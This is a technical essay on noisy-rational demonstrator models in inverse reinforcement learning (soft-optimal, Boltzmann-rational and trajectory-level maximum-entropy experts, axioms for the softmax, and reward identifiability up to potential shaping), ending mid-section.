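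The soft-optimal expert can still prefer a state where it sometimes makes mistakes to one where it can't make any. If we add a state Z whose only action is worth 0, the expert prefers Y to Z, whereas someone worried about slipping would prefer Z. The expert's soft value is 0.13 at Y and 0 at Z. The chance of taking the worse action lowers the average value at Y by 0.24, but the entropy bonus adds 0.37. The bonus is never smaller than the loss, because a log-sum-exp is never below the maximum.

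The soft-optimal expert is therefore more accurately described as valuing having choices than as guarding against errors. Pitis describes the decision between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations as a question of whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

### When the worse route is the more frequent one

The two experts can differ in which action they take more often. In the two-route task, the direct route gives a reward of 1, and each of the four paths through the detour gives only 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann-rational expert takes the detour 38% of the time and the soft-optimal expert takes it 71% of the time.

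The soft Q-value of the detour is $0.5+\alpha\log 4$, so the soft-optimal expert prefers the detour when

$$0.5+\alpha\log 4>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \alpha>\frac{0.5}{\log 4}\approx 0.36.$$

With $n$ equally good options after the detour, the threshold is $0.5/\log n$. A thousand options would lower it to about 0.07, so even a fairly precise expert would usually take the worse route.

A Boltzmann-rational expert's probability of taking the detour rises towards 50% as the temperature increases but never reaches it, and its most frequent action in any state is optimal. Because a soft-optimal expert's most frequent action may be suboptimal, an observer who assumes the wrong model can infer the opposite of the expert's true preference.

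### From single actions to whole paths

The trajectory-level model is the oldest of the maximum-entropy models. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed that, in a deterministic task, an expert follows a path $\tau$ with total reward $G(\tau)$ with probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(G(\tau)/\alpha\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. We can think of this expert as drawing a complete plan at random and then carrying it out without further error, so it has no later mistakes to anticipate.

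In a deterministic, undiscounted task with a fixed starting state, this expert behaves exactly like the soft-optimal one. The soft-optimal policy satisfies $\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$. Each action has only one possible next state, so $Q(s_t,a_t)=R_t+V(s_{t+1})$, where $R_t$ is the reward for that step. Adding up the steps of a path gives

$$\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t\big(R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)=G(\tau)-V(s_0),$$

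because every intermediate value appears once with each sign and the value at the end is zero. The probability of the path is therefore $\exp(G(\tau)/\alpha)$ divided by $\exp(V(s_0)/\alpha)$, which is the same for all paths.

With discounting, the intermediate values no longer cancel. Gleave and Toyer restore the match by raising the probability of the action at step $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$, but the results are no longer true probabilities.

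Ziebart and colleagues' objection to the Boltzmann-rational model mirrors the problem with the detour. They imagined three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The trajectory-level model gives each route a third of the trips. The Boltzmann-rational model gives half of them to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, and the split changes for the return journey.

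As a result, a Boltzmann-rational expert's most likely path may not be the best one. Suppose that each of the four actions after the detour gives a reward of 1.1 instead of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann-rational expert takes the detour 52% of the time, but it divides those trips equally among four paths, so each has a probability of 13%, against 48% for the worse direct route. Under the trajectory-level model, the best path is always the most likely. Here each path through the detour has a probability of 20%, against 18% for the direct route. The best choice is therefore the most likely one among single actions in the Boltzmann-rational model and among complete paths in the trajectory-level model.

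Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They treated the road network as deterministic, so their model was also soft-optimal. On trips held out from training, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. The average log probability of the actual route was −6.85 under their model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann-rational model. The difference in shared distance is small. The difference in log probability may be partly because the team trained their model on a restricted class of reasonably good routes, which leaves fewer alternatives to share the probability.

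### A risky shortcut

When transitions are random, the obvious extension is to multiply the exponential by the probability of each transition along the path:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\big(G(\tau)/\alpha\big).$$

Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with an example called RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting and at a temperature of 1, the models give these probabilities:

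| Path | Transition probability × exp(return) | Trajectory-level | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | $e$ | 2/3 | almost 1 |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | $e/2$ | 1/3 | $6\times10^{-23}$ |
| Shortcut, fails | $e^{-100}/2$ | $5\times10^{-45}$ | $6\times10^{-23}$ |

The soft-optimal expert averages the two outcomes before taking the exponential. The shortcut is then worth $0.5(1)+0.5(-100)=-49.5$, and the expert takes it with probability about $e^{-50.5}$, or $10^{-22}$. The Boltzmann-rational expert behaves the same way because this task has no later choices.

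The trajectory-level expert takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never fails. No policy could produce these results, because half of all attempts at the shortcut fail whatever the agent does. A real agent that took the shortcut a third of the time would earn about −15.8 on average, although it could earn 1 for certain.

Levine traces the problem to how the model values an action. With no discounting, the trajectory-level value is

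$$Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\exp\big((R(s,a,s')+V(s'))/\alpha\big)\Big],$$

where the soft Bellman equation has a plain average. One very good outcome can dominate the average of exponentials, however bad the others are. For the shortcut the formula gives $1-\log 2$, or 0.31, and replacing −100 with minus a million would not noticeably change it.

The two experts still differ at low temperatures. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the soft-optimal expert stops taking the shortcut, but the trajectory-level expert still takes it a third of the time, because the safe path and the successful shortcut have the same reward.

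Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula only as an approximation. In their full version, chance first fixes the outcome of every action, and the exponential rule then applies to the paths those outcomes allow. This is usually too hard to compute, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant $Z$ is the same for every set of outcomes. The second assumption fails in RiskyPath, where $Z$ is $2e$ when the shortcut would work and about $e$ when it would fail.

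The full version still gives the shortcut a probability of one quarter. In this version, the expert chooses as if it knew whether the shortcut would work, so it takes the shortcut half the time when it would work and almost never when it would fail. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, identified this as the flaw in the earlier approach. An agent learns the next state only after it acts, so future states cannot influence its earlier actions.

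Recent work does not always distinguish the models. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the trajectory-level model for stochastic environments. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) presents the formula that includes transition probabilities as the likelihood of a path under the soft-optimal policy, which is correct only if the transitions are deterministic.

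The exact difference comes from repeating the earlier sum with random transitions. Let $\delta_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the expert's luck at step $t$, meaning how much better the outcome was than the average for that action. The soft-optimal expert's probability of following a path is then

$$P(\tau)=\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\frac{G(\tau)-\sum_t\delta_t-V(s_0)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

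A successful shortcut has a return of 1, and subtracting the 50.5 due to luck leaves −49.5. The trajectory-level model does not make this subtraction, so it treats a lucky outcome as something the expert chose.

### Causal entropy and trajectory entropy

The same difference appears in the two models' measures of randomness. Trajectory entropy, the uncertainty in the whole path, includes the environment's randomness as well as the causal entropy of the actions. For a fixed starting state and no discounting,

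$$\underbrace{H(\tau)}_{\text{trajectory entropy}}=\underbrace{\sum_t H(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{randomness of the environment}}.$$

When transitions are deterministic, the last term is zero and the two entropies are equal. In RiskyPath, an agent that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ gains an extra $p\log 2$ of trajectory entropy from the uncertain outcome.

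*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra term "bonus entropy". The bonus alone cannot explain the result in RiskyPath. If a real agent maximised its expected reward plus trajectory entropy, the bonus would raise the value of the shortcut from −49.5 to −48.8. The probability of taking it would double from about $1\times10^{-22}$ to $2\times10^{-22}$, still far below a third.

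Most of the effect comes from letting the model choose among path distributions that no agent could produce. The trajectory-level formula gives the distribution $q$ over paths that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[G(\tau)]+\alpha\Big(H(q)+\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

If $q$ comes from a real policy, the term with the transition probabilities exactly cancels the randomness of the environment, leaving only causal entropy in the brackets. The expression then becomes the soft-optimal objective, so the two models maximise the same quantity. However, the soft-optimal expert can choose only its actions, while the trajectory-level expert can also change the odds of each outcome by accepting a penalty. In RiskyPath, it can make the shortcut certain to succeed for a penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and so avoid the loss of 100.

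*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the same point by noting that the best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true transition probabilities. Levine avoids this by holding the transition probabilities fixed during the maximisation, which leads back to the soft Bellman equation.

The table below sets out the three models. The third column shows the quantity that each model averages over the possible next states.

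| Expert | Probability | Averaged over chance | Agreement with the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ | $R+\gamma V^*(s')$ | Matches soft-optimal if, in each state, soft and optimal Q-values differ by the same amount for every action, as when no choices remain |
| Soft-optimal | $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, with soft $Q$ | $R+\gamma V(s')$, with soft $V$ | Matches trajectory-level if transitions are deterministic, the start is fixed and $\gamma=1$ |
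| Trajectory-level | $P(\tau)\propto\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{G(\tau)/\alpha}$ | $e^{(R+V(s'))/\alpha}$ | Matches both for a single choice with certain outcomes |

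## Why model the demonstrator as stochastic, and how realistic the softmax form is

All three expert models assume that the demonstrator's behaviour is noisy and that the noise has an exponential form. Assuming noise is easy to defend for human demonstrators, but assuming the exponential form is much stronger, since people could be noisy in many other ways.

Some of the noise consists of slips, such as boarding the wrong train. Some comes from limited attention, as when a commuter takes the slower route because they haven't checked the departure board. Some comes from deliberate choices whose reasons the observer can't see. A commuter may prefer the direct train on rainy days because the interchange has no roof, but if the observer's log leaves out the weather, the change of route looks unexplained. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an optimal policy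 almost always picks a single action with certainty. Economists who treat people as optimisers therefore explain why people's choices vary by assuming that they know things the data leave out.

In each case we expect deviations to be rarer when they lose more reward. People take more care when more is at stake, and avoiding the rain might be worth four minutes to someone but probably not forty. Suppose the commuter could also take a bus that needs 90 minutes. The table compares a softmax at a temperature of four minutes with a demonstrator who picks the best route just as often but otherwise chooses at random between the other two.

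| Route | Minutes | Softmax | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting | 46 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Direct | 50 | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| Bus | 90 | 0.001% | 13.4% |

If errors are uniform, a 44-minute mistake is as likely as a four-minute one, which is hard to believe of anyone who knows the routes. This is a good reason to prefer a noise model in which larger mistakes are less likely, but the softmax is only one such model.

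### Luce's choice axiom

The oldest argument for the softmax comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If the commuter picks the connecting route three times as often as the direct train, the ratio should still be three to one after a bus service opens.

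IIA implies that every option has a positive score and that people choose options in proportion to their scores. To get an exponential, we also have to assume that the odds depend only on the difference between the two options' values. Let $\psi(d)$ be the odds for a difference of $d$. The odds of $a$ against $c$ are the odds of $a$ against $b$ times the odds of $b$ against $c$, so

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2).$$

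The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d)=e^{d/\alpha}$, which give the softmax. The argument requires at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the difference works.

Reasonable behaviour can violate IIA. Pitis gives an example in which someone is unsure what the options are worth, so they draw a guess for each one from their beliefs and pick the option with the highest guess. Option $a$ is worth 2 or 5 and option $b$ is worth 0 or 4, with equal probability in both cases. The person picks $a$ three times as often as $b$. If we add a third option that is certainly worth 3, they pick $a$ only twice as often as $b$, because they now pick the third option instead of $a$ when their guesses for $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 0.

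### Hidden shocks to utility

Economists usually derive the softmax from preferences that the observer can't see. In Daniel McFadden's approach from the 1970s, each action has a value $q_a$ that the observer can model plus a random shock that only the chooser knows, and the chooser takes the action with the highest sum. John Rust extended this to sequences of choices in 1987, in a study of when a bus company's maintenance superintendent replaced engines.

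The result is a softmax if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) includes a proof. At a temperature of 1, the probability that action $a$'s total is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-q_a)})$. Action $a$ wins if its total is some number $x$ and all the other totals are lower. Adding up over all values of $x$, with $Z=\sum_b e^{q_b}$ and $u=e^{-x}$, gives

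$$P(a)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(x-q_a)}\exp\big(-e^{-x}Z\big)\,dx = e^{q_a}\int_0^\infty e^{-uZ}\,du=\frac{e^{q_a}}{Z}.$$

If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best total is $\log Z$, the same log-sum-exp that the entropy bonus produces. *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, shows that the random-shock and entropy-bonus models therefore have the same soft Bellman equation and the same policy, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

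A demonstrator with hidden shocks, however, makes no mistakes, and the entropy bonus is a real benefit to it. In the two-route task, the demonstrator at state B can take the best of four draws, one for each action, which adds 1.39 on average. This requires each action to have its own shock, drawn afresh on every visit. If all four actions lead to the same place and the demonstrator doesn't care which one it takes, they share a single shock and the benefit disappears.

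It is less clear why the shocks should be Gumbel. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification. Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott that, with three or more options and independent shocks from a common distribution, IIA holds only if the shocks are Gumbel. In this setting, assuming Gumbel shocks amounts to assuming IIA.

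The obvious alternative to Gumbel shocks is a normal distribution, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses to model people choosing between options they can barely tell apart. The two distributions predict similar behavior for close decisions but very different rates of large mistakes. At a temperature of four minutes, the commuter chooses the connecting route over the direct train 73% of the time with Gumbel shocks and 71% with normal shocks of the same spread. The commuter would choose a route that is 40 minutes slower about once in 22,000 mornings with Gumbel shocks and once in more than 50 million with normal ones. Data on everyday choices are therefore weak evidence about how often a demonstrator makes serious errors.

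### Cautious predictions

The maximum-entropy argument concerns what the observer should predict. Suppose the observer knows only that the commuter's journeys average 47.1 minutes. The commuter could be someone who takes the direct train on 27% of mornings and never takes the bus, or someone who takes the bus on 2.4% of mornings and never takes the direct train. Of all the distributions with this average, the softmax has the highest entropy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this as equivalent to a decision-maker who receives an entropy bonus.

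Ziebart's case for choosing the distribution with the highest entropy is that it gives the best guaranteed predictions. We can score a prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Let $p$ be a softmax over rewards $r_a$ with the observed average reward $c$, and let $q$ be the true distribution, which has the same average. The expected loss is

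$$-\sum_a q_a\log p_a=\log Z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a q_a r_a=\log Z-\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

The softmax prediction's loss depends on the true distribution only through the known average, so it is 0.58 for both of the commuters above. Any other prediction has a higher loss than this if the true distribution is the softmax itself, so no other prediction has a lower worst-case loss.

This is a good argument for an observer who has to predict behaviour and knows little else, but it gives no reason to think the demonstrator behaves this way. The softmax predicts that the second commuter will often take the direct train, which they never do.

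### The cost of information

Two other derivations start from the effort of making a decision. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) suppose that a decision-maker starts with a habitual behaviour and that changing it has a cost. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability $p$ of what remains, that a less probable result has a higher cost, and that narrowing down in two stages has the same total cost as doing it in one. Probabilities multiply across stages and costs add, so the cost must be $-\alpha\log p$. On average, this cost equals the KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, here the habit, so it leads to the same weighted softmax.

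In Matějka and McKay's model, the effort goes into finding out what the options are worth. The decision-maker can ask any questions about the options before choosing, and pays $\lambda$ for each unit by which the answers reduce the entropy of its beliefs. This is roughly a fixed price per yes-or-no question. If the options turn out to have payoffs $v_a$, the decision-maker chooses $a$ with probability

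$$P(a\mid v)=\frac{P_0(a)\,e^{v_a/\lambda}}{\sum_b P_0(b)\,e^{v_b/\lambda}},$$

where $P_0(a)$ is how often it chooses $a$ overall. When the options look alike beforehand, all the $P_0(a)$ are equal and the formula is an ordinary softmax. Noise is also graded by cost here, because someone with more at stake chooses to find out more.

Prior knowledge can remove all the randomness. Suppose the connecting route is four minutes faster on some mornings and four minutes slower on others, and $\lambda$ is four minutes. If both are equally common, the commuter checks a little and picks the faster route 73% of the time. But if the connecting route is faster on more than 73% of mornings, checking isn't worth the effort, and the commuter takes that route every day. The direct train then has probability zero, so this commuter is not softly rational. The derivation therefore supports the plain softmax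 best for people who are new to a choice, whereas imitation and reward learning usually rely on people who know the task well.

### Chance and choice in Pitis's axioms

These routes mostly explain why choice probabilities are exponential. Pitis also wants to explain why a state's value should include an entropy bonus, even though such a bonus conflicts with standard decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes. At B, where four actions are worth 0.5 each, any random choice among them should therefore be worth 0.5, but the soft value at a temperature of 1 is 1.89.

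Pitis's solution is to apply the independence axiom only to chance, meaning randomness that the environment imposes. The axiom covers lotteries over fixed plans, in which the agent never randomises. It therefore leaves open the value of a point at which the agent makes its own choice. A separate assumption extends the averaging to chance events that lead to later choices, which gives the usual equation for $Q$. To fix $V$, Pitis adds two monotonicity conditions and two versions of IIA. The monotonicity conditions require that better actions are more likely and that improving an action never lowers the value of the choice. The versions of IIA are:

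- *Policy IIA*: the odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- *Value IIA*: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.

Policy IIA gives the softmax by Luce's argument. Value IIA, which is new, implies that losing an action the agent takes half the time always reduces value by the same amount, whether the alternative is one equally good action or two that the agent takes a quarter of the time each.

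Let $f(p)$ be the loss from removing an action with probability $p$. With two actions, the value of the choice is the value of either action plus the loss from removing the other one, so $q_1+f(\pi_2)=q_2+f(\pi_1)$. Combining this with the softmax gives

$$f(p)-f(1-p)=\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With three actions, we can start from the first and add the other two in either order. The total must come out the same:

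$$f\Big(\frac{\pi_2}{1-\pi_3}\Big)+f(\pi_3)=f\Big(\frac{\pi_3}{1-\pi_2}\Big)+f(\pi_2).$$

The function $f(p)=-\alpha\log(1-p)$ satisfies both equations. Pitis shows that no other function does by considering the difference $h$ between another solution and this one. If $h$ had a positive maximum at some probability $p$, then by the second equation it would also have to take that value at $p(1-p)$, and then at smaller and smaller probabilities. But $h$ must approach zero as the probability shrinks, because removing an action that the agent almost never takes barely reduces the agent's value. The same reasoning rules out a negative minimum. Adding up all the actions' contributions gives the log-sum-exp, and substituting it into the equation for $Q$ gives the soft Bellman equation.

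Almost everything specific to the soft-optimal expert comes from Value IIA. A Boltzmann-rational expert also satisfies Policy IIA, but it values a state by its best action, so removing any other action doesn't change the state's value, however often the expert takes that action. An expert that values a state by its average reward also violates Value IIA, since removing one of several equally good actions doesn't change the average. Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and shows that, given the other axioms, it is equivalent to requiring that $\partial V/\partial Q(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)$. This is so close to the formula for soft value that the axiom may restate the entropy bonus rather than explain it. Pitis concedes that the axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable.

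Pitis also offers the axioms as rules for designing an agent, not as a description of people. To use the theorem to support a model of human demonstrators, we would need evidence that people obey the axioms. Policy IIA is easy to test by adding or removing options, and it has a well-known weakness.

### Ten paraphrases and one different reply

Gérard Debreu pointed out the weakness of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. In the now standard version of the objection, a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under IIA, the train and the red bus must remain equally likely. The blue bus must be as likely as the red one, so each option has a probability of one third. The model therefore predicts that the traveller will take the train less often,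 even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

Pitis gives a version for language models. Suppose a model chooses among eleven replies of equal value, of which ten are paraphrases of each other and one says something different. A softmax gives the paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the different reply about 9%. The mistake is to give each paraphrase its own independent hidden shock, although anyone who likes one of them will probably like the others.

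The nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978, deals with this by sorting the actions into groups, or nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an action within it. Within nest $k$ the choice is a softmax with inverse temperature $\beta_k$, and the probability of the nest is

$$P(k)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\mu}{\beta_k}\log\sum_{a\in k}e^{\beta_k Q(a)}\Big).$$

When $\mu=\beta_k$ for every nest, this is the ordinary softmax. When $\mu$ is smaller, similar actions take probability mainly from each other. If the ten paraphrases share a nest, their combined probability is 76% when $\mu$ is half of $\beta_k$, and close to 50% when $\mu$ is a tiny fraction of $\beta_k$. The drawback is that someone has to decide which actions belong together.

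Matějka and McKay's model needs no such list, because a decision-maker who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff treats them as one. Adding a blue bus therefore doesn't change the probability of taking the train. Partial similarity has more surprising effects. In one of their examples, the train is worth 0.5 for certain and each bus is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the buses are always equally good, the traveller takes a bus half the time. If exactly one of them is good each day, the traveller spends all their effort finding out which and never takes the train.

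Duplicates are an especially serious problem in robotics, where every path has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adjust the trajectory-level model by dividing each path's exponential by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

$$p(\tau)\propto\frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{\int s(\tau,\tau')\,d\tau'}.$$

The similarity $s$ is largest for paths with identical features, such as distance from an obstacle, and falls off as the features diverge.

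Bobu and colleagues tested the adjusted model with an online study in which people chose a route around an obstacle. A control group saw equally short routes on the left and the right, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same routes plus two more on the right, all equally short. The ordinary softmax predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while the adjusted model predicts no change. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the adjusted one. With so few people, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so the study can't show whether the extra routes had no effect or a modest one. A nested logit with $\mu/\beta_k$ at about 0.24 would match the result exactly. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither the softmax nor the adjusted model predicted.

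### Errors that repeat

Nested logit and the similarity adjustment change the probabilities of a single choice. The softly rational expert also draws each choice afresh, so once we know the state and the expert's policy, its earlier actions don't help us predict the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that this is wrong for people, whose mistakes tend to be consistent. Someone who has taken a slightly longer route to work for four days will probably take it again on the fifth.

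They propose applying the exponential to whole policies. A person first draws a policy with probability

$$p(\pi)\propto\mu(\pi)\,\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $\mu(\pi)$ is a starting weight, and then keeps to it. An observer who sees some of the person's actions can use Bayes' rule to work out which policies remain likely. Laidlaw and Dragan choose starting weights that favour policies with a strong preference for one action in each state.

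We can apply this to the commuter by letting the policy be a fixed probability of taking the connecting route and $J$ be the negative of one journey's expected duration. With a temperature of four minutes and Laidlaw and Dragan's setting for the starting weights, the observer at first gives the direct train a probability of 33%. After the commuter has taken it four mornings in a row, the probability rises to about 95%. Under a softmax with the same temperature and known journey times, it stays at 27%.

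The set of all policies is too large to handle directly in most tasks, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. They then trained a second network to predict each action from the ones before it, using games played by 50,000 of these policies.

Their main test used records of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and each model had to predict a player's next action from the game so far, in three kitchens. Neither the soft-optimal expert, which they call Boltzmann rational, nor a model of optimal play predicted better than random guessing in any kitchen. The distribution over policies did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games in the same kitchen, although it had seen no human data before the game began.

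This is striking evidence against the soft-optimal expert, but two details weaken it. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing. A game had around 1,200 steps in about three minutes, or roughly 0.15 seconds per step, so people may often have been too slow to act. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the soft-optimal expert did better, though still not as well as the other two models. They had also set its temperature by how well it played, not by how well it matched people, and a different temperature might have improved its predictions.

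Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play with each model and tested them with a simulated human. Partners trained with the distribution over policies did consistently better than those trained with the soft-optimal expert. However, giving them a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, even though memory should let a partner adapt to someone's habits. They suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

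The argument about repeated errors is strongest when the reward is known, as it was here. When it isn't, an observer could also explain four days on the longer route as a preference for it. The observer can't tell a persistent mistake from a persistent preference by behaviour alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

### Noise around a bias

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people's errors are partly systematic. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses studies in which people saw a sample of balls and judged which container it came from. A softmax model described their decisions well and predicted how they would respond to changes in the experiment, but it also had to allow for errors in how they weighed the evidence. In one online experiment with 30 people, 62% relied too heavily on what they knew before seeing the sample, and the other 38% on the sample itself. None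 fitted the description of an unbiased reasoner with random noise. The softmax may therefore model the noise around someone's typical behaviour well even when that behaviour is not optimal.

Evidence from games is also mixed. Quantal response models, which apply the softmax to players who respond to each other, are a common explanation for why people depart from game theory's predictions. But *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) argues that these models cannot account for all the combinations of strategies that players choose.

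It is often hard to tell noise from a systematic rule. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) asks whether people whose choices perfectly fit a model of limited rationality are following that model or maximising utility with some noise. It proposes comparing each model's fit to the real choices with its fit to randomly generated ones. This can rule out some explanations for a given person, but according to the paper, a definitive answer that applies to everyone is unlikely.

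## What a stochastic expert reveals about its reward

If a demonstrator does choose by a softmax, an observer can learn from its less frequent choices as well as from its usual ones. Suppose an expert faces the same choice again and again, among three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An optimal expert would show only which action is best, not how the other two compare or how much worse they are. A softmax expert with an inverse temperature of 1 takes the three actions 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time, and the logarithms of the ratios give back the reward differences:

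$$\log\frac{0.665}{0.245}\approx 1,\qquad \log\frac{0.245}{0.090}\approx 1.$$

The expert's choices still don't reveal the overall level of the rewards, since rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same behaviour. The observer also has to know the temperature, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature.

### Immediate reward and future value

In a task with several steps, the same calculation gives differences in soft Q-values between actions in the same state:

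$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

The policy does not show how much of a soft Q-value is immediate reward and how much is the value of what follows. In the two-route task at a temperature of 1, the observer can infer from the expert's choices that the detour's soft Q-value is 0.89 higher than the direct route's. But that difference could come from a reward for the detour itself or from the value of the four actions at the end of it.

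We can write down every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for an action, averaged over the possible next states. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives this reward in terms of the policy and the soft value $V$, which the observer does not know. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function $v$ of the state can take the place of $V$, so the compatible rewards are exactly

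$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar had already proved the equivalent result in 2002 for the hidden-shock models that economists use.

To see why $v$ is free, pick any $v$, build the reward from the formula, and check what a soft-optimal expert would do with it. Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The log-sum-exp of this over actions is

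$$\alpha\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\alpha}=v(s)+\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation for the reward we built from it. With $\gamma<1$ that equation has only one solution, which means that $v$ is the expert's soft value under this reward and $\pi$ is its policy.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward has $nk$ numbers, but the policy determines only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state.

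The simplest choice is $v=0$, which makes the reward $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this reward "myopic" because every state then has a soft value of zero and the expert has no reason to look ahead. In the two-route task, it assigns −1.23 to the direct route, −0.35 to the detour and −1.39 to each of the four actions that follow. None of these match the true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, but the direct path's total is still 0.5 higher than that of any path through the detour, as it is under the true rewards.

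### Potential shaping

The totals stay in line because any two compatible rewards differ by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. If we build one reward from $v_1$ and another from $v_2$, the difference between them is the average of this expression over next states, with $\Phi=v_1-v_2$.

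Potential shaping resembles a refundable deposit. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it enters a state and pays $\Phi(s')$ when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Over a whole path, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from the same starting state by the same amount. In a task that ends, this holds only if the final state has a potential of zero. At each state $s$, shaping shifts all the soft Q-values by $-\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the softmax.

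In the two-route task, suppose we give state B a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of zero. The reward for the detour then rises from 0 to 0.5, and the reward for each of the four actions at B falls from 0.5 to 0. An expert who gets the 0.5 for taking the detour behaves exactly like one who gets it for the action at B.

The cancellation also lets an observer compare policies without choosing a $v$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under the log-probability reward as under the true reward. To score a policy, the observer follows it through the environment and sums the discounted log-probabilities of its actions under the expert's policy. The score differs from the policy's true value by a constant that depends only on where the task starts.

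### Next-state redistribution

A reward may also depend on which next state occurs, as when a commuter dislikes being late as well as spending time on trains. The expert chooses before it knows the outcome, so only the average matters. Skalse and Abate define next-state redistribution as any change to the reward that leaves this average the same for every state and action:

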